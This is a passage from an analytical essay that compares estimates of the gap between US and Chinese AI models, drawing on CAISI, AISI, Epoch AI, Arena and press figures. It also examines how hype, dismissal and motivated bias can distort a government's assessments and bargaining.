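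A more serious concern is that CAISI has a stake in the answer. NIST's September 2025 announcement of an earlier evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes the Commerce Secretary as saying that "American AI dominates". That evaluation had found the largest gaps in software and cyber, so CAISI already knew where Chinese models were weakest when it tested V4 Pro. An organisation that commits to its tests in advance can't choose them by their results, but it can still favour subjects in which its own side is known to be strong. However, a government has good reasons to care about software and cyber whoever is ahead.

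CAISI's next results do not look slanted. Z.ai, another Chinese company, placed its GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which was only weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, a model six months older, but its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. An office determined to exaggerate the American lead would have had little reason to publish the second finding. Small decisions about testing can still change the results considerably. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, which is more than the difference between most of the leading models on those tests.

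### The arithmetic of 2.7 percent

According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk to 2.7 percent by March 2026. The figure appears to come from Arena, a service where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The top American model there, Opus 4.6, scored 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, scored 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's score. The article gives both scores but not Stanford's method for calculating the percentage.

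Arena scores work like chess ratings. If two models' scores differ by D points, the leader should win a share of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their comparisons. For 39 points this comes to about 56 percent, so people would prefer the Chinese model's answer 44 times in 100.

The 2.7 percent figure has no clear meaning because the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to 8.4 percent, but the leader would still win 56 percent of the time in either case.

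The Next Web contrasts the 2.7 percent gap with one of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures came from several major benchmarks, so they are not comparable with the newer one if it comes from Arena. The gap may well have shrunk a great deal since 2023, but the difference between these figures does not show by how much.

CAISI's scores use a similar scale, on which GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points and V4 Pro had 800. Dividing the difference by 800 would give a gap of 58 percent, which would be just as meaningless. The proper reading is in odds. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by 10, so 460 points multiply them by about 14. (With CAISI's rounder rule of three times the odds for every 200 points, the answer is about 12.)

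If V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93 percent chance. On an easier task that V4 Pro solves 90 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 99 percent of the time. The same difference in ability therefore looks like 43 percentage points on one test and 9 on another. Almost any gap in ability will look small on a benchmark where both models score near the maximum, such as the three in mathematics.

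The factor of 14 comes from a statistical model fitted to all the tests, and the factor on a single test can be very different. On SWE-Bench Verified, GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent and V4 Pro scored 74 percent, so their odds of success differ by a factor of only 1.5. On the cyber benchmark the factor is about 5.

The 39-point and 460-point gaps also come from comparing different models at different times. GPT-5.5 came out in April, after Stanford's comparison. Opus 4.6, the American leader on Arena in March, scored 999 in CAISI's tests, 199 points above V4 Pro, or about three times the odds. More than half of the 460-point gap therefore comes from using a newer American model. CAISI's published results also omit ByteDance's model, which might have done better than V4 Pro.

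Arena and CAISI would measure different things even if they tested the same models. Arena records which answer people prefer, while CAISI records whether the model completed a task. A model can write pleasing answers to everyday questions and still fail to break into a computer network.

### Lags in months

A lag in months avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero and is easier to understand, but it depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

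In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by an average of four months since January. That average covers a few months of open models from any country, whereas the seven-month lag for China is an average over several years of Chinese models, so the two figures don't show that China's lag has shrunk. Open-weight models and Chinese models are different groups, since OpenAI has released an open-weight model and Alibaba kept its Qwen3-Max closed. Epoch AI's overview page, *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about three months from an earlier comparison of open and closed models, in October 2025, so the gap between those two groups had grown slightly.

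The four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on the index, or 2 points a month. Epoch AI's margin of error for a single model is often 2 or 3 points in either direction, so the estimated lag for any one model could easily be wrong by a month or more.

Researchers have studied the gap most closely in cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The institute had earlier measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

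AISI used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, each needing a specific skill, V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model five months older. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. V4 Pro did worse on this than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best American models at cyber tasks even when it was new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also thinks it slightly underrated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

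The lag doesn't account for cost, which matters if relative power means what a state could do in a contest. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for each one with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts could matter a lot if success was partly luck, but they would not help if V4 Pro always got stuck at the same step.

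A lag also normally measures how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese models have now. Governments may care more about how long China will take to reach the present American level, which will be longer if American models have just made a large jump. AISI observed such a jump in April 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and cautions that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag does not show whether open models will make the same jump.

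### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The claim in that headline rested largely on votes at Arena. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which produces the parts of a website that users see. K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking.

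Moonshot's own results covered 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Anthropic's newest public model, Fable 5, on 12. The blogger scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the ability to carry out multi-step tasks. None tested cyber skills, and they included little serious mathematics.

He then measured K3's lag on two indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which ranked K3 third in the world, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's index, using a preliminary score he calculated himself. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58 percent of its weight to multi-step tasks and short coding problems, so he thinks it reflects everyday usefulness better than it reflects general ability. This is a reasonable argument for using Epoch AI's index,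 but a company choosing a coding assistant might sensibly prefer the other.

He also projected that if Moonshot and Z.ai kept improving at their recent pace, they would match Mythos Preview about eight and a half to nine months after its release. He suspects that all these figures are too low, partly because American companies spend longer on safety testing before a release. Someone who wanted to find a smaller gap could adjust them downward, for example by citing AISI's remark that it had not got the best out of open models.

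Other observers drew different conclusions from the same release. The newsletter Interconnects cut its estimate of the gap from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5 months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, put the gap at only weeks, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which the two government institutes published a week after the release, tested whether K3 could turn each of 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into an attack. The best American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in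 one of its ten attempts. The evidence is thin, since K3's overall cyber score rests on the browser test alone, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the American lead had disappeared.

By mid-September K3 had fallen from third to ninth place on the Artificial Analysis ranking, overtaken by newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. The drop may overstate how far K3 had fallen behind, because a rank does not show how far apart the scores are, and several similar American models can quickly push a rival down. Still, the timing of a measurement matters, because the gap tends to look smallest just after a Chinese release, which is also when journalists are most likely to write about it.

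### The newest figures

In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. The state-owned newspaper took the figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, an investment research firm, which had put the gap at about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. In July, ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported the same series' figure for June, 6 percent. It mentions rankings on LiveBench, a benchmark that may be the basis of the series, but neither article explains what the percentages are percentages of.

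If the percentages compare shares of questions answered correctly, they are more informative than percentages of an Arena score. A gap of 3 percent might then be the difference between 80 percent correct and about 78. The size of the gap would still depend on how hard the questions were.

Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, reports a gap of "just 3%", but this is the gap between open and closed models, whatever their country. It therefore doesn't confirm Stanford's figure of 2.7 percent for the gap between the United States and China. Stanford also measured the gap between open and closed models and found that it had grown from 0.5 percent in August 2024 to 3.3 percent, while the gap between the two countries was closing.

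The largest recent figure comes from *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026), a late November article on the technology news site Tom's Hardware. Ahmed wrote that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. He projected this from an estimate of three to six months that he attributes to Mozilla, and nobody had measured a nine-month lag.

It was based on a Reuters report from the previous day, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). People familiar with the companies said that Z.ai's next major model was late and might slip into 2027, and that Moonshot's might not appear until the middle of that year. They blamed new American limits on renting advanced chips abroad and better defences against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers.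 If Chinese releases slipped by three months and American ones did not, a six-month lag would become nine months. The projection is plausible, but it depends on anonymous sources and on American companies keeping up their pace.

Actual measurements from the autumn agreed more closely. In September, Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, and in October it found them six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models about six and a half months behind across dozens of tests. In December, Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year had consistently shown Chinese models behind.

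All of these figures leave out companies' unreleased models. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) observes that the governments and companies of both countries have no reason to disclose their progress or constraints. It also judges that the gap between models is "narrower than benchmarks suggest", though it calls its scoring of the competition qualitative.

### Different questions and different yardsticks

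| Figure | What it compares | Date (2026) | Author | Author's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 months | V4 Pro, on benchmarks DeepSeek reported | April | DeepSeek, as read by CAISI | Sells the model |
| About 8 months | V4 Pro, nine benchmarks | May | CAISI | Part of a department that promotes American AI |
| 2.7% | Best Chinese and American models, probably Arena scores | March | Stanford, reported by The Next Web | None obvious |
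| 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Chinese and American models since 2023 | Data to end of 2025 | Epoch AI | None obvious |
| 4 months | Open and closed models, general ability | May | Epoch AI | None obvious |
| 6 months; 4 in cyber | GLM-5.2 | July | CAISI | As above |
| 4 to 7 months | Open and closed models, cyber | July | AISI | A short lag makes its warnings more urgent |
| 1.2 to 1.6 months; 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3, on two indexes | July | scaling01 | Has a public position in the debate |
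| 3 to 5 months | Chinese or open models after Kimi K3 | July | Interconnects | None obvious |
| About 3% | Chinese and American models, measure not stated | October | Bloomberg Intelligence, reported by China Daily | Sells research to investors; the newspaper is state-owned |
| 3% | Open and closed models | Undated | Mozilla | Promotes open-source software |
| 6 to 7 months | Open and closed models, cyber | October | Epoch AI | None obvious |
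| Up to 9 months | A projection for Chinese models | November | Ahmed | Works for a news site that needs readers |
| About 6.5 months | Chinese and American models, dozens of tests | Late in the year | 80,000 Hours | Disputes the claim that the US cannot afford to slow down |

Many of these figures describe different things and can all be right. Open models may be four months behind closed ones in general ability and six or seven in cyber, and people may prefer the websites a Chinese model builds even though it cannot break into a browser. A forecast of nine months does not contradict a measurement of six. An official who needs to know when criminals will have today's cyber tools should look at open models from any country, because criminals can download them.

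Some estimates of the same thing still conflict. DeepSeek's estimate of a two-month lag and CAISI's of eight months both describe the overall ability of the same model in the same spring. The two lags for Kimi K3 came from one person in one article. These differences come from the choice of tests and the weight given to each, and there is no factual answer to how much mathematics should count compared with cyber. People with no stake in the result could disagree about the weights, so someone with a stake can choose the most convenient measure without saying anything false.

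The smallest figures in the table mostly come from organizations that benefit from a small gap, such as DeepSeek, China Daily and Mozilla. That pattern fits motivated bias, but it would also appear if each organization had reported on the subject it knew best. A better test is whether an organization keeps using the same measure after the results stop favoring it. CAISI partly passes, since it published GLM-5.2's four-month cyber lag, but by then it had also added a new cyber benchmark and no longer listed results for abstract reasoning.

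Most 2026 estimates of the gap in general ability are between four and eight months, counting only those that use broad sets of tests not selected by a developer. The main exception is Kimi K3's lag of less than two months on the Artificial Analysis index.

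## How hype and dismissal can distort a government's view of the AI gap

A government could accept that Chinese AI is four to eight months behind American AI and still badly misjudge relative power, because it also has to decide how much that gap matters. Hype exaggerates AI capability, or the importance of a lead in it, beyond what the evidence supports, while dismissal discounts either one more than the evidence warrants. The same official can do both, for example by overrating China's newest model and ignoring how widely Chinese factories use older ones.

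### What a lead is worth

Suppose two rivals with equally good AI would each have a 50 percent chance of getting their way in a long contest, and each month of lead adds 2.5 percentage points to the leader's chance. A six-month lead then gives the leader a 65 percent chance. If the leader thinks it is 12 months ahead, it will put its chance at 80 percent. It will also put its chance at 80 percent if it knows the lead is six months but thinks each month adds 5 points. The two mistakes make the leader equally demanding, but better tests of AI models would correct only the mistake about the length of the lead.

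Real power surely doesn't grow this smoothly, and nobody knows how much a month of lead is worth. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, and China as betting that adoption, scale and the use of AI in physical systems will matter more. Officials can therefore agree on the size of the gap but disagree about what it means for power. If Americans think each month of lead adds 5 percentage points and the Chinese think it adds nothing, both could accept that the gap is six months, but the Americans would put the United States' chance at 80 percent and the Chinese would put it at 50 percent.

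The evidence for China's bet is mixed, so someone who wants either country to look stronger can find a figure to support that view. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, casts doubt on a clear Chinese lead in adoption because the surveys conflict. In a 2024 survey, 83 percent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones. A McKinsey survey in 2025 found the two regions almost level. Later that year, Microsoft estimated that 15 percent of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26 percent in the United States, though China still had about 2.6 times as many users because of its larger population. China has more than five times as many factory robots, while American companies dominate cloud computing.

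Open-weight models may give China another kind of strength. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) argues that wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. However, Beijing cannot take back a model that a foreign company has downloaded, so the models' popularity may give China less leverage than this figure suggests.

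America's bet on spending more to stay ahead in AI is also unproven. *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Robert Trager of Oxford University on whether a country could follow closely behind the leader and get much of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. Trager said that "we really don't know the answer to that". If a country could, the extra spending needed to stay in front would be wasted. American officials have a reason to hope the spending pays off, since CSIS calculates that without investment in computing equipment and software, the American economy would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025.

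### The reaction to DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, the day of President Trump's inauguration. According to Pigman's *Trump warns of 'wake-up call' as low-cost Chinese AI jolts sector* (2025), it attracted little attention at first. A week later, after DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, a sell-off wiped about $1 trillion off American stocks. GZERO Media's *What DeepSeek means for the US-China AI war* reports that Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value in a day. The model had not changed during that week, so the timing suggests that investors were reacting partly to the publicity, though they may have needed the week to understand the model.

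DeepSeek's claim that it had trained the model for less than $6 million alarmed them most. Meyer points out that this figure left out the cost of earlier research and experiments. Outsiders also could not be sure which chips DeepSeek had used. GZERO Media observed that markets were nevertheless taking the company "at its word".

Many of the people Pigman quotes found support in R1 for something they already wanted. The last column of the table is an inference from each speaker's position.

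| Speaker | Response to R1 | Reason to favour that response |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | It justified reversing President Biden's orders on AI safety | The White House had already reversed them |
| Adam Kovacevich, head of a technology trade group | The top concern must now be that America wins | Technology companies might face fewer rules |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | The model was impressive for its price, and OpenAI would speed up some releases | OpenAI sells competing models |
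| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | DeepSeek may have secretly used banned chips | He had spent heavily on Nvidia's chips |
| Nvidia | DeepSeek had complied with export controls | It sells the chips |

Motivated bias could produce this pattern, but so could the ordinary habit of fitting new evidence to existing beliefs. Trump's own response is harder to explain by interest, because he did more than raise the alarm. He called R1 a "wake-up call", but Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a ‘wake-up call’ for U.S. tech* (2025) reports that he also called it "a positive", because American companies might get the same results for less money.

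Sacks said that Biden's rules had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar, but Meyer points out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies.

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that he found R1 much less surprising than investors did. He judged DeepSeek's model to be close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, roughly 7 to 10 months before DeepSeek trained its model in November or December 2024. Amodei suggested that costs normally fall about fourfold a year. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a model of the same quality should have cost roughly $9 million to $13 million by then. DeepSeek claimed to have spent less than $6 million, but on a model that Amodei considered weaker.

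Amodei had an interest in this conclusion too. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* notes that he had recently called for stronger chip export controls. Only Anthropic knows exactly what Sonnet cost, but outsiders can check the rest of his reasoning, and some later work supports it. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), analysis after R1's release suggested that simply extrapolating existing trends could have predicted its performance.

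If that is right, many people were shocked because they had dismissed Chinese AI, and some then began to hype it. But *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* also says that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese progress in AI. Both claims can be true if different observers made each mistake, or if the same observers first overrated China and later underrated it.

Opinion shifted quickly again in July 2026. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that within days, new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead from months to weeks. The article appeared in the South China Morning Post, which discloses that Alibaba owns it. Ryan Fedasiuk, who had estimated the gap at weeks, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

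### From press shocks to official assessments

R1 clearly affected what politicians said, but its effect on intelligence assessments is much harder to trace. In March 2025, two months after the release, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published its annual threat assessment (ODNI, 2025). The section on Chinese technology shows no sign of panic. It says that China "almost certainly" has a strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. It describes a boom in generative AI but does not name DeepSeek. The agencies may have considered R1 unimportant or may have written most of the text before the shock.

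The next assessment, from the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), has a separate section on AI. It calls China "the most capable competitor" and says that China aims to take over global leadership by 2030. The first statement is a ranking and the second describes an intention, so neither shows how far behind China is. The section doesn't estimate the size of the gap, and *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), the intelligence director's testimony to the Senate, doesn't either. The wording would fit a lead of two months or two years, so nobody could later judge whether it was right.

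The assessment makes a stronger claim about the value of a lead, which is that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage", but its AI section does not explain how large the advantage is or how long it might last. The agencies offer policymakers more information in classified briefings, which may answer these questions. The public has to get its numbers from companies, journalists and outside testers, and these sources disagree.

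News coverage can also make an official statement sound more alarming. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) says Gabbard described a "China-run" extortion operation that had used AI the previous August. In her published opening statement, she attributes the operation only to "cyber actors". She may have named China elsewhere in the hearing, but someone who read only the article would wrongly think her opening statement contained this evidence about Chinese AI.

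Alarm about a rival can also help justify spending, as it did for the Air Force during the missile gap. An analyst quoted by Meyer predicted that R1 would increase federal investment in AI. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, expects the new assessment to pressure the government to reconsider cuts to research budgets. Neither forecast shows that any department has exaggerated China's AI capabilities to get more money.

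A commentary in The National Interest (2026) grades the assessment's treatment of cyber threats highly but criticizes the document for hedging on the most pressing dangers, including adversaries' current cyber operations. Such criticism gives agencies a reason to sound more certain next time, even if their evidence hasn't improved.

### Evidence and interest in what people say about the gap

In 2025 Sacks said that the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead of China" in AI models. He warned in the same Fox Business article, *China closes gap in AI model development*, that America could "hobble" itself with excessive regulation. A small lead makes regulation look more dangerous, so the estimate suited his argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that politicians regularly use the idea of an AI arms race this way. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said that the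 way to beat China was to out-innovate it instead of adopting European-style rules.

Sacks's estimate was still plausible. It was shorter than Amodei's 7 to 10 months, but it overlapped with the range that Epoch AI later reported for Chinese models. He also volunteered reassuring estimates, which someone who wanted only to frighten people would not have mentioned. He thought Nvidia was about two years ahead of the Chinese chip designer Huawei, and that TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of advanced chips, was several years ahead of its Chinese equivalent.

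Sacks's argument is weaker where it moves from the size of the lead to the case against regulation. A rule that delayed American models by a week would matter little even if the lead were only three months. He needed to show how long a particular rule would delay them, which can't be inferred from the gap alone. He also raised the stakes by saying that winning the AI race would keep the United States the dominant power of the 21st century.

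Chinese executives have sometimes been more pessimistic about China's AI prospects than American officials have. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had a less than 20 percent chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, warned that the gap might be widening, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years.

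Lin's estimate is about overtaking the leaders, and Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026) specifies that he meant through fundamental breakthroughs. Chinese companies could stay just three months behind for five years without proving him wrong. His pessimism is therefore compatible with Sacks's estimate of a short lead.

These statements went against national pride, and Tang's also went against a commercial interest, since Zhipu and another Chinese AI company, MiniMax, had raised more than $1 billion on the stock market that week. But the executives also wanted more computing power. Lin complained that Alibaba's was "stretched thin" by serving customers, which left little for research. Beijing might respond to that complaint with subsidies, while an American official could conclude either that export controls were unfair or that they were working and should stay.

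The executives were at least right that American companies have far more to spend. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each.

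American officials have often attributed Chinese progress to copying. In September 2026, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* reported that the US government had accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale distillation" of American models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reported such campaigns. All three compete with the companies they accuse, but the accusation may well be true.

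Even a true accusation of copying can lead readers to underrate Chinese skill. Chan calls the campaigns serious but says they "do not fully explain" China's progress. He points to methods Chinese companies have invented to get more out of limited computing power, including a DeepSeek technique adopted by Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Better defences would leave Chinese companies unable to keep up if copying explained all their progress, but would only slow them down if their own research explains much of it. The delays to Chinese models that Reuters reported in November 2026 do not settle the question, because the United States tightened access to chips at about the same time.

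Chan also testified that Chinese policymakers are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He said they want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services.

One reading is that Beijing has a different strategy. Chan describes its 2017 national AI plan as already aimed at putting AI to use across the economy. The American controls on advanced chips came five years later, so Beijing could hardly have chosen that aim to excuse a chip shortage. Americans who assume that China must want AGI because they do could be repeating the mistake of the missile gap, when analysts expected the Soviets to copy American priorities.

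The other reading is that Beijing discounts the AGI race because it is behind. Chan attributes China's approach partly to its limited access to computing power and capital, and says the United States would have a decisive advantage if only computing power and AGI mattered. That gives Beijing a motive to believe that AGI matters less. DeepSeek and Alibaba, however, do talk about building it.

Both readings may be partly true, since China could have preferred practical uses from the start and held to that preference more firmly once it ran short of chips. The readings imply different outcomes if the shortage ended. Beijing would probably keep putting most of its effort into practical uses if that is its settled strategy, but turn to AGI if it is focusing on practical uses only because it lacks chips.

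### Testing for motive

No study seems to have measured these biases in governments' assessments of AI, so any claim that one has distorted an official view is an inference. Benefiting from a claim is weak evidence of bias. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who observes that many prominent promoters of the AI race story profit from it through investments or permissive rules. These promoters may still sincerely believe the story, and it may be true.

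An agency is probably biased if it quickly accepts welcome results but demands more proof of unwelcome ones. Researchers could test for this by giving officials the same evaluation of two AI models with the countries' names swapped. If officials found more faults in the evaluation when it put China ahead, its quality could not explain the difference. Public statements about DeepSeek's R1 are a poor substitute for such a test. Musk questioned the company's account of its chips, for example, but he may have had good reasons to be suspicious.

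Another sign is an estimate that changes with policy while the evidence stays the same. The threat assessments contain one suspicious case, though it does not concern the AI gap. In 2025 the agencies described Chinese use of AI to spread disinformation. Defense One found no meaningful mention of the subject in the 2026 assessment or hearing, although such material had continued to spread. The Trump administration had meanwhile dismantled American efforts against disinformation. Gabbard told senators that the assessment was structured around the priorities in the president's security strategy, so the agencies may have dropped the subject without changing their view of it. A leader who relied on the public text would still get a less complete picture of the rival.

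A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it, because the speaker had a reason not to make it. Suppose an official would call the race close 90 percent of the time if it were close and 80 percent of the time if it were not. A listener who thinks the odds are even should be only 53 percent sure that the race is close after hearing the official say so. If a Chinese executive would admit to a widening gap 40 percent of the time when it was widening and 10 percent of the time when it was not, his admission should move a listener from even odds to 80 percent sure that the gap is widening. But if the executive wants more chips and would give the same warning 30 percent of the time when the gap was not widening, the listener should be only 57 percent sure. Lin's and Tang's statements therefore deserve some extra weight, but less than they would if the speakers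 had nothing to gain.

When officials speak differently in private and in public, the difference can show what they really think. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces an account of background conversations with senior members of the Biden administration, who were reportedly blunter about China in private than in public. They said they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead in AI. If the account is accurate, their fear was real rather than invented to sell a policy. But officials often use background conversations to get a message out without attaching their names to it. Internal memos would be better evidence, and historians may have to wait decades for them.

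### What misjudged leads do to a negotiation

Suppose the United States and China are negotiating over chips, inspections and limits on dangerous AI, and the disputed terms are worth 100 in total. If the talks fail, they will race, and each will lose 10 by racing, whoever wins. The leader's true chance of winning is 65 percent. A government that overrates the lead estimates this chance at 80 percent, and one that underrates the lead estimates it at 50 percent. Under the rule from Fearon's model, a settlement exists unless the leader's estimate of its own chance is more than 20 percentage points higher than the laggard's estimate of that chance.

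| Leader's view of the lead | Laggard's view of the lead | Least the leader accepts | Most the laggard gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (65%) | Accurate (65%) | 55 | 75 | Settlement between 55 and 75 |
| Overrated (80%) | Overrated (80%) | 70 | 90 | Settlement that favours the leader |
| Overrated (80%) | Underrated (50%) | 70 | 60 | No settlement |
| Underrated (50%) | Underrated (50%) | 40 | 60 | Settlement that favours the laggard |
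| Underrated (50%) | Overrated (80%) | 40 | 90 | Many possible settlements, but both sides are afraid |

The numbers are invented, and nobody has estimated them for AI. In this example, an error blocks a settlement only when the leader overrates its lead and the laggard underrates it. This could happen even if both sides agreed on the benchmarks and on how many days Chinese models are behind American ones. American officials would overrate the lead if they thought the best models decide everything, and Chinese officials would underrate it if they thought adoption does.

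If both sides overrate the lead, they can still settle because they share the error, but the laggard gives up too much and may abandon the agreement once it discovers the truth. If both sides underrate the lead, the leader settles for about 50 when it should have insisted on at least 55, so it has the same reason to regret the agreement.

Hype about the value of winning makes agreement harder in a different way. Suppose both governments believe that the winner will dominate the century, which doubles the value of the disputed terms to 200. They can now settle only if their estimates of the leader's chance of winning differ by no more than 10 percentage points. If the leader puts its chance at 80 percent and the laggard correctly puts it at 65, the leader insists on at least 150 and the laggard offers at most 140. With the same estimates and the original stakes of 100, they could have settled.

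Warnings about the dangers of AI can have the opposite effect and make a deal easier to reach. If both governments thought that a race would do each of them 40 units of harm, because it might end in disaster, they could reach a deal at the higher stakes while disagreeing by up to 40 percentage points about the leader's chance of winning. A leader that put its chance at 80 percent could then reach a deal with a laggard that put the leader's chance at 50 percent. This would be true even if the warnings were exaggerated.

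Claims meant for a domestic audience can also affect a negotiation, because the rival hears them too. When Sacks says that China is only three to six months behind, he may strengthen the case against regulation at home and encourage Beijing to hold out for better terms. If his claim lowered Beijing's estimate of America's chances from 65 to 55 percent, the most China would give up would fall from 75 to 65. Lin's pessimism could help his company get chips but weaken Beijing's bargaining position.

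Governments would find it hard to correct each other's mistakes by demonstrating their AI capabilities. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose effects states can show. Claims about AI are hard to verify, and some developers have concealed how much their systems relied on human work. Some demonstrations would also destroy the advantage, since a country that revealed a new way of breaking into networks would help its rival fix the vulnerability.

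The model gives the widest range of settlements when the leader underrates its lead and the laggard overrates it, but the model leaves out each side's fears about the future. Suppose the leader is considering a three-month pause to test its models for safety. If it is really six months ahead, it will still be three months ahead afterwards. But if it thinks it is only two months ahead, it will expect to end up a month behind and may refuse to pause. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that leaders who misjudge how close a race is could take risks that make a catastrophe more likely.

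A frightened laggard might consider preventive action, such as sabotaging data centres. Suppose both sides correctly put the leader's present chance of winning a contest at 65 percent. A contest now is worth 25 to the laggard (35 minus 10). If the laggard expects the leader's chance to reach 90 percent next year, it expects a contest then to be worth nothing (10 minus 10) and the leader to be able to demand everything. The laggard has little reason to trust an agreement that the leader could break in a year, and may decide to act while it still can. An exaggerated forecast of how fast the lead will grow could therefore be dangerous even if both governments judge the present gap correctly.

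China's response to export controls is the closest thing to evidence of such a reaction. The United States restricted chip exports partly to preserve its lead, and Chan says the restrictions slowed Chinese AI in the near term. They also led Beijing to make self-sufficiency in chips a priority, an effort he compares to the Manhattan Project. He thinks the controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long run. The U.S. Intelligence Community similarly says America's lead is driving other powers to build competing AI industries. But China had already wanted its own chip industry for decades, so fear of falling behind cannot be the only cause.

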